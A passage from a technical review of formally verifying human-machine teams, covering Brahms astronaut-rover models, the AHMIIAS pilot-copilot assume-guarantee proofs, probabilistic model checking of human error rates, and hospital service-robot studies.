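Each repair needs information about people that the logic doesn't supply, such as which impossible worlds a pilot would fail to rule out. Algorithmic knowledge looks the most promising for human operators because a cognitive architecture could provide the procedure. If each inference took at least one 50-millisecond cycle, an analyst could ask what the pilot could work out within two seconds. But all the uncertainty about the cognitive model's rules and numbers would carry over to the analysis.

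### Astronauts and rovers

In a team, what each member believes depends largely on what the others have told them. Masci and colleagues used PVS to model how information flows among several operators (cited by Wang and Pinto). Researchers studying astronauts and robots have mostly used Brahms, a language for describing how people and machines actually work together, including how they talk, wait and interrupt each other.

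Each agent in Brahms has a list of beliefs, which may differ from the facts. Rules called workframes specify what the agent does when it holds certain beliefs, and thoughtframes let it infer new beliefs from old ones. An agent believes only what it started with, perceived, heard or inferred through a thoughtframe, so logical omniscience doesn't arise, but the modeller has to write every inference by hand.

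Workframes can also conflict, in which case their priorities decide what the agent does. Researchers have combined Brahms with model checking to analyse the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. The crew descended, and so did the other aircraft. This collision could not happen in a model whose pilots always give priority to the collision-avoidance system, so the analyst has to allow for pilots who obey the controller in order to find it.

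Brahms was built for simulation, and Mavridou and colleagues call its descriptions semi-formal, so a Brahms model must be translated before anything can be proved about it. Luckcuck and colleagues report that Bordini, Fisher and Sierhuis translated Brahms into Jason, a programming language for agents with beliefs and goals, and model-checked temporal logic properties of an astronaut and a robot working together. Webster and colleagues later modelled an autonomous rover that assists an astronaut on the Moon or Mars and must decide which of several competing jobs is most important. They translated this model automatically for the model checker SPIN and verified that the rover carried out mission-critical and safety-critical operations correctly.

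Requirements for such a team have to cover beliefs as well as actions. Suppose the rover must help an astronaut in trouble. An analyst might write this as two properties, where B now means "the rover believes":

G (B trouble → F rover helps)

G (trouble → F B trouble)

The first concerns the rover's priorities, and a rover that never notices anything would satisfy it. The second concerns communication and sensing, and depends partly on the astronaut, who may have to report the problem.

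Webster and colleagues modelled their astronaut on predictions of how one would behave during a surface excursion, so their proof covers only that behaviour. Brahms models are most credible when they are based on observations of people at work. Nobody has yet worked beside an autonomous rover on Mars, so the closest substitute is a rehearsal on Earth. Rehearsals could show, for example, how often astronauts stop talking because they are concentrating, which the rover may be unable to distinguish from a broken radio or an unconscious astronaut.

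## How can a pilot and an autonomous copilot be proved safe together?

The rover proofs mainly concern what the machine does around an astronaut whose behaviour the analyst has predicted. Another approach treats the person and the machine as two components of one system. The analyst specifies what each must do, then proves that the team is safe if both do it.

The most fully worked example is AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems), a Collins Aerospace project with the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technology. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes its main case study, in which a pilot and an automated copilot fly an AW609, a passenger aircraft with tilting rotors that takes off vertically.

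The project needed two proofs. The first shows that the team has certain safety properties if the pilot and the copilot both meet their requirements. The second shows that the copilot's program meets its requirements, but there is no such proof for the pilot.

### Two scenarios and the rules of the cockpit

In the unreliable-sensor scenario, the aircraft flies between tall buildings that disturb its GPS. It can also get its position from a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and an inertial measurement unit, which tracks the aircraft's motion. The copilot detects that the GPS position differs from the other two, tells the pilot that GPS is unreliable, and gives the position according to the other sensors. The pilot then agrees or disagrees.

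In the aborted-landing scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle blocking the landing pad and calls off the landing. The copilot reminds the pilot about the GPS, works out routes to other landing sites, and presents the best one with its reasons. The pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives. The researchers chose the two scenarios so that the pilot would notice the problem first in this one and the copilot would notice it first in the other.

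The researchers derived the copilot's duties from crew resource management and built two of its rules into the design: whoever passes on information waits for an acknowledgement, and the pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but makes the final decision. They used these rules to work out what the interface had to allow. Because the copilot can detect an unreliable sensor, it must tell the pilot and be able to receive the pilot's decision on whether to keep using the sensor. The researchers then included those two messages in the formal model.

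Crew resource management is a sensible source of requirements, since airlines have long experience with it and most pilots think automation should follow the same rules, according to a survey cited by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. But a button press is weaker evidence than a spoken acknowledgement, because the automated copilot registers only which button the pilot pressed, while a human copilot can hear hesitation in the captain's voice. Crew resource management also requires crew members to monitor each other explicitly, which the two rules in the AHMIIAS design don't cover.

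### How contracts combine

A single model containing every detail of the pilot, the copilot's program, the sensors and the aircraft would quickly become too large to search. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this by replacing each component with a contract. Let *M* be the set of everything a component can do, *A* the behaviours that satisfy its assumptions and *G* those that satisfy its guarantees. The component meets its contract if

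*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

Each component guarantees certain outputs whenever its inputs meet its assumptions. To prove a property of the team, the analyst shows that each component's assumptions follow from the other components' guarantees, and that the guarantees together imply the property. Neither step requires looking inside a component.

A delay in the model keeps the argument from being circular, even though the pilot's and copilot's actions depend on each other. The pilot's answer at each step depends on the message the copilot displayed at the previous step, and the copilot then acts on that answer. If both have kept their contracts so far, the analyst can work out what the pilot may do next, then what the copilot may do, and so on for a flight of any length.

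The researchers described the team in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard notation for a system's components and the connections between them. Their model has components for the pilot, the copilot, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. Once there is weight on the wheels, it is too late to abort a landing. The researchers wrote the contracts in the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment (AGREE), an extension of AADL that translates them for a model checker.

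### What the pilot has to promise

The central guarantee for the pilot concerns alerts. For GPS, it is

prev(¬GPS reliable) ↔ (answer = agree ∨ answer = disagree)

where "prev" refers to the previous step. Read from left to right, this means that if the copilot has just reported GPS as unreliable, the pilot answers at the very next step. Read from right to left, it means that the pilot answers only if there has just been a report. The pilot therefore can't use this answer to challenge a sensor that the copilot still considers reliable, although a real pilot who looks out of the window might have good reason to.

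Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the word "requirement" in quotation marks when it applies to the pilot, because engineers can't impose requirements on a person as they can on a component. They treat these guarantees as expectations, which simulator experiments with a pilot could check and the interface could sometimes enforce. For example, the display could grey out the command to abort a landing whenever the aircraft isn't landing. An interface could similarly enforce the right-to-left half of the formula by offering the answer buttons only after an alert, but it can't enforce the other half because it can't make a pilot press a button.

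### One property proved from the parts

The researchers listed nine properties of the team and proved all of them in AGREE. The table groups the properties by the contracts each proof needs.

| Team property | Contracts needed |
|---|---|
| The pilot responds to alerts about unreliable sensors. | Pilot |
| It never happens that only one sensor is reliable (three properties, one for each sensor). | Copilot |
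| The copilot recommends the active sensor unless that sensor becomes unreliable. | Copilot |
| If the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable and the copilot has recommended another, the team switches to it. | Copilot |
| If the pilot disagrees, the active sensor doesn't change. | Copilot |
| The active sensor is one of those on board. | Copilot |
| An unreliable sensor is active only if the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a step ago. | Both |

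Only the property in the last row depends on the pilot and the copilot together. AGREE proves it automatically, but the GPS case can also be proved by hand. The claim is that if GPS is active and unreliable, it was already unreliable one step earlier, and a reliable sensor was available at that earlier step, then the pilot must have disagreed.

1. The copilot reported GPS as unreliable a step ago, so by the pilot's contract the pilot now answers "agree" or "disagree".
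2. By the copilot's contract, it recommends a reliable sensor if there is one. A step ago, it therefore recommended something other than GPS.
3. If GPS was the active sensor a step ago and the pilot now agrees, the copilot switches to the sensor it recommended, so GPS is no longer active. This contradicts the starting point.
4. If another sensor was active a step ago, the copilot could have switched to GPS only by recommending it, which step 2 rules out.
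5. The pilot must therefore have disagreed.

Step 1 depends on the pilot's contract. Without that contract, the pilot could stay silent, the copilot would wait, and the unreliable GPS would stay active.

The property in the first row, that the pilot responds to alerts, restates one of the pilot's guarantees, so AGREE proves it because the researchers assumed it. Someone who saw only a list of nine proved properties could easily mistake it for a discovery about pilots.

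The properties about reliable sensors also guarantee less than they seem to. The copilot counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close enough to the one reported by at least one other sensor. Closeness is mutual, so there can be two or three reliable sensors, or none, but never exactly one. Two sensors that agree therefore count as reliable even if both are wrong, in which case the copilot would ask the pilot to reject a correct GPS.

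The nine properties also don't require the team to have the right position. A pilot who wrongly insists that GPS is working can fly on it indefinitely without violating any of them. The property that applies here requires the sensor to stay the same, because the pilot has the final decision. This reasonably protects the pilot's authority, but it makes safety depend on the pilot judging well as well as promptly.

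### Checking the copilot's program

The team proof assumes that the copilot satisfies its contract. The researchers wrote the copilot in Soar, the cognitive architecture mentioned earlier, which here runs the machine instead of modelling the person. A Soar program consists of if-then rules. In each cycle, the rules whose conditions hold propose actions, Soar selects one, and further rules carry it out. The researchers chose Soar partly because its logical rules are suited to verification and partly because it can learn.

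One rule proposes taking off if the copilot is in its takeoff state, the aircraft is in vertical flight mode and the throttle is below 0.9. The researchers wrote a translator that turns such rules into transitions for nuXmv, a model checker that handles whole and real numbers as well as finite lists of values. The takeoff rule becomes a transition that sets the current action to "takeoff" if those conditions hold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The translation simplifies Soar in some ways, such as letting a rule either have priority or not, with no finer ranking.

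They ran 24 queries on the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. They used some to check whether the copilot reached a certain stage of the flight, or whether the throttle always stayed at or below its maximum of 1.0. They used others to check behavior under faults, such as whether an excessive GPS error always led the copilot to mark the sensor as unreliable. The unreliable-sensor queries took 6 to 67 execution steps, and the aborted-landing queries took 44 to 140.

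The copilot's behaviour also depends on the aircraft, so the researchers added a template of inputs based on the flight simulator X-Plane, including the relationship between throttle and altitude. Without it, the model checker produced counterexamples that the template had prevented. In one, the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, which is rightly excluded as unrealistic. In another, the sensors went wrong and returned to normal before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. This is less obviously unrealistic, because an aircraft passing between buildings could well lose an accurate GPS position for a moment. A proof that relies on the template may not cover this case.

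The proof also leaves out a separate Java program that calculates the differences between the sensors, finds nearby landing sites and plans routes over less populated areas. The rules that nuXmv checks use its results, so an error in the route planner could send the aircraft to a bad landing site even if every rule were correct.

### Nine findings

The combination of formal verification and simulation turned up nine errors:

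| Type | Number | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's design | 5 | It missed the pilot's "agree" or "disagree". |
| | | It missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing. |
| | | It never reset the command to abort a landing after dealing with it. |
| | | Its rules didn't cover a throttle setting of exactly 0.9, and the throttle went above 1.0. |
| | | It didn't check that the sensor it was about to recommend was reliable. |
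| Translation | 2 | The translator included a part of Soar's internal structure that it should have left out. |
| | | It declared some real-number variables as whole numbers. |
| Copilot's requirements | 1 | Misplaced brackets changed how it selected the recommended sensor. |
| Pilot's "requirements" | 1 | The pilot chose a landing site one step too late. |

The first two design errors are failures of teamwork because the copilot's rules did not respond to the pilot's answer. For "agree" and "disagree", the Java interface, not the program that was supposed to make the decision, handled the answer, so a pilot trying out the system might have seen nothing wrong.

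The second translation error is the most worrying. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that declaring a variable incorrectly caused "all properties that should not prove to prove". This can happen when a model contradicts itself. If the model has no possible runs, every statement about all runs is true because no run can violate it. The researchers became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately. A routine precaution is to give the model checker a false property and confirm that the proof fails.

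The error in the pilot's "requirements" differs from the other eight. Engineers can repair a program by changing it, but changing the pilot's contract so that the modelled pilot chooses a landing site one step sooner doesn't make real pilots any faster. The repair is correct only if real pilots can do what the new contract says.

### Where the two proofs fail to meet

For the proofs to form one argument, the requirements that nuXmv checks must match the guarantees that AGREE assumes. Several did not match because the researchers had designed the copilot's program and the architecture model in parallel. For example, the architecture model has a recommended sensor, but the program has no such concept.

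Another difference is that AGREE's logic refers to the past, as in "a step ago", while the logics in nuXmv refer to the future. The two can express the same things, but referring to a variable's earlier value in nuXmv is awkward, so the researchers wrote properties that matched the intent of each guarantee as closely as they could. For the rule about changing sensors, they checked that the copilot keeps the current sensor until it is faulty and the pilot agrees. The AGREE version also requires another reliable sensor to be available and specifies which sensor comes next.

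The missing reliability check is the kind of error that such a gap can leave undetected. Step 2 of the proof above relies on the copilot recommending a reliable sensor, but the program doesn't ensure this. The team theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the copilot the researchers built, because that copilot doesn't meet its contract.

Suppose GPS is unreliable, and the program judges reliability in the same way as the architecture model. If lidar and the inertial unit agree, both are reliable and the copilot can safely recommend either. If they disagree, no sensor is reliable. The copilot in the architecture model should then recommend nothing, but the real program could still propose a switch to lidar. A pilot who accepted would probably think the problem was solved, when the aircraft no longer had a reliable position estimate. The check also matters if a sensor fails while the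 pilot is deciding.

Timing was another difference. In simulation, the copilot sometimes repeated a command because the Java program had not yet carried out the first one. The researchers fixed this by having the copilot store its last command until that command took effect.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose that future work build the program from the architecture model and keep the two synchronised, which would remove the mismatches. But in slides that accompany their paper, Neogi and colleagues warn that using one model as the single source of truth makes it a source of common-cause failures, because an error in the model spreads to everything engineers derive from it. The misplaced brackets were such an error. The researchers found the missing reliability check by comparing two descriptions they had written separately. It might be best to generate the program from the model but have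 somebody else write the properties that check it.

### When the pilot doesn't answer

The 2021 study left silent or slow pilots to future work. The project later used AMASE, which extends AGREE to model component faults. The analyst describes a fault, such as a sensor that gives wrong readings, and the tool determines which team properties no longer hold. The pilot is a component in the model, so the pilot can also have faults. Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* mentions a delayed response among the faults the project analysed.

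Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, report what happens when the pilot doesn't answer at all. Two team requirements fail. One is that the pilot responds, which fails by definition. The other is the property proved above, about when an unreliable sensor may be active. These are the two rows of the earlier table that need the pilot's contract. AMASE found a counterexample with two steps:

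| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Active sensor | Sensor 1 | Sensor 1 |
| Is sensor 1 reliable? | No | No |
| Size of its error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Sensor recommended a step earlier | – | Sensor 2 |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |

At the second step, the copilot has recommended a reliable sensor and is waiting for permission to use it. The error is growing, even though the copilot has done everything its contract requires. The fault is in the division of authority, which gives the pilot the final decision but doesn't specify what happens if the pilot doesn't make one.

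The tool presents counterexamples like this as columns of variable names and values. *Creating Better System Models* (Kahn, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), a presentation by MathWorks and Collins Aerospace, gives three reasons why systems engineers don't use formal methods more widely: cryptic results, a lack of commercial tools, and poor integration with their existing modelling tools.

If the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds, the newer copilot switches to a reliable sensor by itself, provided the error is within the "safety threshold", which elsewhere in the paper means the most serious range of errors. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested this automatic switch in simulation. The switch may not remove the counterexample, because the errors there are at the two intermediate levels. It also conflicts with the original contract, under which the active sensor stays the same unless the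 pilot agrees to a change, so adding it means changing the contract as well as the program and repeating the team proof.

Assuming that the pilot always answers an alert, or never does, is crude. An analyst could replace the contract with a cognitive model in which the chance of an answer depends on what else the pilot is doing. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes earlier work that successfully applied model checking to non-trivial ACT-R models, so this may be feasible for a task as small as answering an alert.

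### A copilot that learns when to warn

Pilots may differ in how large a sensor error has to be before they want a warning, and too many warnings distract them. The project therefore designed the copilot to learn each pilot's preference. In the version by Ganeriwala and colleagues, errors fall into four ranges. The copilot never warns about errors in the normal range and always warns about errors in the safety range. It learns whether to warn about errors in the two ranges in between, levels 1 and 2, separately for each sensor.

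The copilot learns by reinforcement, which means that rewards and penalties adjust a number attached to each choice. A warning becomes more likely in similar cases if the pilot accepts it and less likely if the pilot rejects it. In the experiments, the pilot was a script set to require a warning whenever the error reached 9, the start of level 2. The copilot scored +1 when its decision matched the script's and −1 when it didn't.

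Neogi and colleagues conclude that deciding when to stop such training is more a matter of judgment than of science. After about 35 of the 50 trials they report, the value for warning had settled near 1.70 and the value for not warning near −1.60. However, different starting values could lead to different final thresholds. The copilot gave fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different phases of the flight.

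The copilot's behaviour can still vary after its learned values have settled. One of the selection methods the researchers tried, Boltzmann selection, picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(value/*T*), where a higher "temperature" *T* makes the copilot experiment more. If the copilot had to choose between the two values above for the same error, it would warn 96% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 75% at a temperature of 3. This variation is a good reason to keep the safety range outside the learning process.

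Davis writes that the project proved each requirement for the learning version, and Neogi and colleagues repeat this. However, Ganeriwala and colleagues explain that their architecture model doesn't represent the learning algorithm, or how an answer changes the likelihood of later warnings. The copilot's contract requires it to treat a sensor as reliable when the error is in the normal range and as unreliable when it is in the safety range. Other guarantees cover the exchange of alerts and answers, including that the pilot answers within a given time. AGREE proves that the team requirements follow from these contracts. The result holds whatever the copilot learns about levels 1 and 2, as long as its program obeys the fixed rules and the pilot answers.

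Nobody proved that the learning settles, that it ends up matching the pilot's preferences, or that those preferences are safe. The evidence for the first two comes from trials with the script. On the third, the paper includes a set of preferences in which the pilot wants warnings about level 1 GPS errors but not about the larger level 2 errors. Another requirement could rule this out by making the copilot warn about any error larger than one it would already warn about. Florida Tech now leads a project with partners including Collins Aerospace that aims to develop certification processes for aircraft systems that learn.

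In this design, when the pilot answers "disagree", the current sensor stays in use and the copilot learns to warn less often about errors of that size. A pilot who rejects one warning for a good reason, perhaps because the correct position is obvious from the window, therefore makes the same warning less likely on a night when nothing is visible.

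## How likely is the team to fail?

The proof about the pilot and copilot fails if the model allows the pilot to leave an alert unanswered. An ordinary model checker checks only whether a failure is possible, so the proof fails whether real pilots ignore one alert in ten or one in a million. To find out how likely a failure is, analysts attach probabilities to the steps of the model.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

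The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain, in which every transition has a probability that depends only on the current state. A typical property is

P≤*p* [F≤*T* failure]

which means that the probability of reaching a failure within *T* steps is at most *p*. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, give an example from computer networks: the probability that a server takes more than one second to respond is at most 0.02.

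A probabilistic model checker can compute such a probability by working backwards. Let *p*ₖ(*s*) be the chance of failing within *k* steps from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is itself a failure, and 0 if *s* is not a failure and no steps remain. Otherwise it is an average over the possible next states *s*′:

*p*ₖ(*s*) = Σ P(*s* → *s*′) × *p*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

Suppose the operator of the machine that sounds two alarms misses each alarm with probability 0.1. The probability of harm is 0.1 if the operator misses the first alarm and 0 if the operator answers it, so the overall probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This team would meet a requirement that the probability of harm be at most 0.02.

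### The same miss rate, nearly three times the risk

That calculation assumes that missing one alarm doesn't make the operator more likely to miss the next. Suppose instead that the operator is overloaded in 10% of operations, and then misses half the alarms. To keep the overall miss rate at 0.1, the operator must miss about 5.6% of alarms the rest of the time. The chance of missing both alarms becomes

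0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.056² ≈ 0.028

The team now violates the requirement, even though the operator still misses one alarm in ten. Nine out of ten double misses happen when the operator is overloaded. In the table, the overload varies, but the overall miss rate is 10% in every row.

| How often overloaded | Misses when overloaded | Misses otherwise | Misses both alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 10% | 1.0% |
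| 5% of operations | 50% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| 10% of operations | 50% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 20% of operations | 50% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 10% of operations | 90% | 1.1% | 8.1% |

The overall miss rate by itself shows only that the chance of missing both alarms is somewhere between 0 and 10%.

Nobody can observe overload directly, but an experimenter can count how often operators who miss the first alarm also miss the second. This happens 10% of the time if misses are independent, and 28% of the time in the 2.8% row. In a thousand operations, operators would miss the first alarm about 100 times and both alarms about 10 or 28 times, so a fairly small study could distinguish the two cases.

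An analyst who has no such data can leave the probability of overload unspecified and model the team as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain in which some choices have no assigned probabilities. The model checker then computes the highest and lowest chance of failure over all the ways of making those choices. With the miss rates from the 2.8% row, the chance of missing both alarms lies between 0.3%, if the operator is never overloaded, and 25%, if the operator always is. That range is too wide to be much use. Similar calculations can be used to choose the machine's actions, and *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots that share a task with a person.

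### Computing a probability or estimating it

Computing the probability exactly requires covering the whole state space, so state explosion is a problem here too. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of a Bluetooth protocol model with more than 10¹⁰ states, but a model with continuously changing fatigue or battery charge is much harder to analyse.

Statistical model checking instead estimates the probability by simulating the model many times and calculating the fraction of runs that satisfy the property. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that this works particularly well when the model assigns a probability to every choice and the property covers a limited time. *AS2FM* (2025) applies the method to full models of robot control systems.

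The number of runs needed depends on how accurate the estimate has to be. Let ε be the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. It is enough to have

*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which gives 18,445 runs. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula, and this is the method's great advantage. But halving the error takes four times as many runs. An error of 0.01 is slightly too large to reliably distinguish 0.01 from 0.028, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 73,778 runs.

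Ordinary simulation is impractical for estimating the probability of very rare failures. If the team fails once in a million operations, 18,445 simulated operations have a 98% chance of showing no failure at all. The tool would report a probability of 0, give or take 0.01, which is equally compatible with one failure in a hundred. Estimating the failure probability to within a tenth of its value would take about 184 trillion runs according to the formula. The formula overstates the number of runs needed for rare events, but even collecting a hundred failures would take about a hundred million runs, or three years at one run per second. Analysts can simulate a version of the model in which failures are more common and then correct for the difference, but this works well only if they already understand well how the failures happen.

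Exact computation works even for small probabilities, but it can give a failure probability to six decimal places even when the human error rate used as input is doubtful.

The same caution applies to ε and δ, which describe only the error from running a limited number of simulations. With enough runs, a model that treats misses as independent will yield an estimate very close to 0.01, even if the real operator is sometimes overloaded and the true figure is 0.028.

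### Where error rates come from

Engineers had methods for estimating human error rates long before anyone put those rates into a model checker. One of them, HEART, starts with a nominal rate for a type of task and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely. For a routine, well-practised task done quickly, the nominal rate is 0.02. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and the analyst judges how fully that condition applies. If the answer is 40%, the rate becomes

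0.02 × (1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1)) = 0.1

which is the rate in the alarm example. If the analyst had said 20%, the rate would be 0.06, and the chance of two independent misses would fall from 0.01 to 0.0036. A difference of opinion about how rushed the operator is therefore changes the result almost threefold.

Another technique, THERP, has rules for errors that are not independent. If an error has a basic rate *N*, its probability straight after a previous error is (1 + 6*N*)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + *N*)/2 for high dependence. With *N* = 0.1, these are 0.23 and 0.55. The overloaded operator's probability of 0.28 is slightly above the moderate value, so an analyst who chose that level would get a double-miss probability of 0.023, which is close to the right answer, but the choice of level is again a judgement.

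Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a pharmacy study that used human-reliability estimates to set the probabilities in a model, and the method by Son, Bolton and colleagues does something similar for task models. Both approaches make good use of existing knowledge, but the estimates may come from industries and equipment very different from the team's.

Another way is to learn the probabilities from data. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also mention an insulin-pump study that did this for patients' behaviour. Such data is better evidence than an analyst's judgement, at least for patients who use the pump as the patients in the study did. If a manufacturer redesigns the pump because of the analysis, patients may use it differently, and the probabilities will need to be measured again.

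Data can also come from the wrong situation. The human model in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) learned from recordings of pedestrians with no robot among them, so it can't show how people react to one. In *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026), a robot that helps with cooking and cleaning used ten simulated trials of each of 11 tasks to estimate how often a person's actions fail, then refined the estimates in later trials. The researchers had programmed the failures into the simulation, so the robot learned their assumptions about people. Ten trials are also very few, since an action that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of not failing in any of them.

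### A robot that wears out the patient

The most extensive series of studies comes from researchers at the Politecnico di Milano and concerns robots that guide patients and assist staff in hospitals. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used the statistical version of Uppaal to model a robot that leads a patient along an endless corridor. The patient's fatigue runs from 0 to 1. A rested patient who walks for *t* seconds reaches

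*F* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

and an exhausted patient who rests recovers at a similar rate. The robot starts and stops at random and takes no notice of the patient. The chance that the patient passes out while the robot is moving was negligible in the first five minutes but exceeded 90% after two hours.

The researchers chose λ = 0.005, which they describe as exhaustion after about 15 minutes of walking. The formula gives 0.989 at 15 minutes and never reaches 1, so exhaustion must mean a value slightly below 1. With λ half as large, the patient could walk for 30 minutes without a break, and the robot would be much less likely to keep moving for that long. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody had measured in patients. The conclusion that the robot should monitor the patient's fatigue is much better supported, because it holds for any patient who can tire before the walk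 ends.

Later versions of the model draw each person's fatigue rate from a distribution that depends on age and health. They also represent free will by drawing a random number at regular intervals. If the number is high enough, the person starts or stops walking without being told to.

*Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2023) adds sudden medical emergencies and human errors such as ignoring an instruction, taking too long over a task, or leaving a safe mode too early. If the person ignores each instruction with probability *q*, the chance of ignoring *k* in a row is *q*ᵏ. With *q* = 0.2, the chance of ignoring three in a row is 0.8%. Each attempt is independent of the last, as in the simplest alarm model, so a patient who has stopped listening altogether is very unlikely in this model.

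They then gave each person a profile that made some errors more or less common. In one scenario, a robot guides a patient to the waiting room, helps a doctor fetch equipment, and takes the patient to be treated. With ordinary profiles, the chance of finishing within 700 seconds was about 80%. It fell to about 55% with an inattentive patient and about 25% with a patient prone to medical emergencies. Finishing late counts as a failure, just as a collapse does, so the 25% doesn't mean that three in four such patients come to harm.

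Lestingi and colleagues write that the error rates were "arbitrarily chosen" because there was too little data. They wanted to show how the analysis could help a designer, and did not claim that the percentages were accurate. The size of each drop depends mostly on how severe they made the profile.

Some of the other findings depend less on the invented rates. The doctor's inexperience with robots hardly affected the outcome of the scenario above, because the doctor walks at about 1.4 metres per second and the robot moves at 0.26 at most, so they are rarely close enough for a mistake to matter. In an emergency scenario where the doctor works right beside the robot, the same inexperience cut the chance of success by more than 70%. Even if every percentage is wrong, a hospital could reasonably conclude that training matters most for staff who work within reach of the robot.

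### What happened with a real robot

*Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's predictions with 337 runs of a real robot, totalling about 64 hours. In one test, the robot led a person from an office to a cupboard. With a time limit of 75 seconds, the model and the real runs both gave a success probability of 95%. With a limit of 40 seconds, the model predicted 43% and the robot achieved 50%, the largest gap in these tests.

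The agreement is good, but the people were virtual. Their behaviour came from scripts the researchers generated from the same human model they used for the predictions. The runs are therefore good evidence about the robot, its battery and its communications but, as Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge, not conclusive evidence about people.

The 95% figures are also based on too few runs to reveal much about rare failures. Uppaal stops once its estimate is accurate enough, which in this study meant within five percentage points. That takes fewer runs when nearly all of them succeed, so the tool stopped after only 29, compared with up to 395 for predictions closer to 50%. A result of 95%, give or take 5, allows for anything from no failures to one in ten.

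The model also helped compare designs. In a longer scenario with two patients, the frailer patient's fatigue peaked at an estimated 60%. When the researchers had the robot fetch this patient first, which left more time to rest before the second walk, the estimate fell to 38%. Both estimates used the same assumptions about fatigue, so the improvement is more credible than either figure.

In *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi then tested what happens when people do things that the model leaves out. The original model had people standing or walking. In the new runs, they might also sit, run, carry loads or walk in uncomfortable heat. An algorithm used 5,407 simulated runs of one scenario to learn a human model with five times as many states, and the researchers then repeated their predictions for all six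 scenarios. The table shows the estimated chance of success within the longest time limit for each scenario, with a margin of five percentage points.

| Scenario | First estimate | Estimate after learning | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and patient, version used for learning | 95% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Doctor and patient, second version | 95% | 79.3% | 74% |
| Doctor and patient, third version | 95% | 75.3% | 81% |
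| Two doctors and two patients | 93.7% | 74.1% | 80% |
| Two robots, first doctor gets the medical kit | 95% | 85.1% | 89% |
| Two robots, second doctor gets the medical kit | 91.2% | 81.3% | 80% |

The first estimates of the chance of success were between 6 and 21 percentage points too high. In the first row, 19.5% of runs did not finish the mission in time, almost four times the predicted 5%. This was mainly because people tired faster than the model allowed, and the robot's controller tells tired people to stop and rest. After learning, every estimate in the table was within six points of the observed rate.

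This is the best evidence in the series that a richer human model gives better predictions, because five of the six scenarios played no part in the learning. In those five, a real user controlled the simulated people and their fatigue data came from physical trials, so the observations didn't come from patients and doctors going about their day. The algorithm learns which activities people do and how tiring they are, but not yet how likely people are to do them. Lestingi and colleagues plan to add this likelihood, which matters most for estimating the chance of a human error.

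### Workload and trust

In the alarm example, overload was just a label for a state in which the operator misses more alarms. Human factors researchers have much richer theories of workload, but Wang and Pinto report that workload has no commonly accepted formal definition. Most theories compare the mental resources a task demands with those the person has available. In the prevailing theory, people have separate resources for different activities, such as seeing and hearing, or spatial and verbal tasks, and performance suffers when any one runs out. A pilot who is too busy looking outside to notice a warning light might therefore still hear a spoken alarm.

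Researchers measure workload from performance, from people's own ratings or from physiological signals, and these measures often disagree. Performance can also get worse when workload is very low, so a model in which errors only increase with workload would leave out the errors people make when they are bored. For a safety analysis, it may be best to avoid defining workload and instead measure the model's inputs directly, by recording how often people miss an alarm in each situation and how often one miss follows another.

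Trust changes with experience, so a model of it must include transitions between levels of trust. In an invented example, an operator who trusts the alarms answers 95% of them, and one who has lost trust answers 60%. Each false alarm has a 20% chance of destroying the operator's trust permanently. After five false alarms, the chance that the operator still trusts the system is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance of answering the next real alarm is 71%. If each false alarm had only a 10% chance of destroying trust, the operator would have an 81% chance of answering. A designer could use such a model to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, but only after measuring how quickly real operators lose trust.

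In *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues try to increase trust rather than model it. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals", and want the robot to earn it by predicting and explaining failures. They created 1,000 versions of a hospital mission by varying details such as the patient's health, the doctor's position and the robot's speed. They used statistical model checking to find which versions were likely enough to succeed, and trained a machine-learning program to predict this quickly while the robot is working. Another program explains each prediction.

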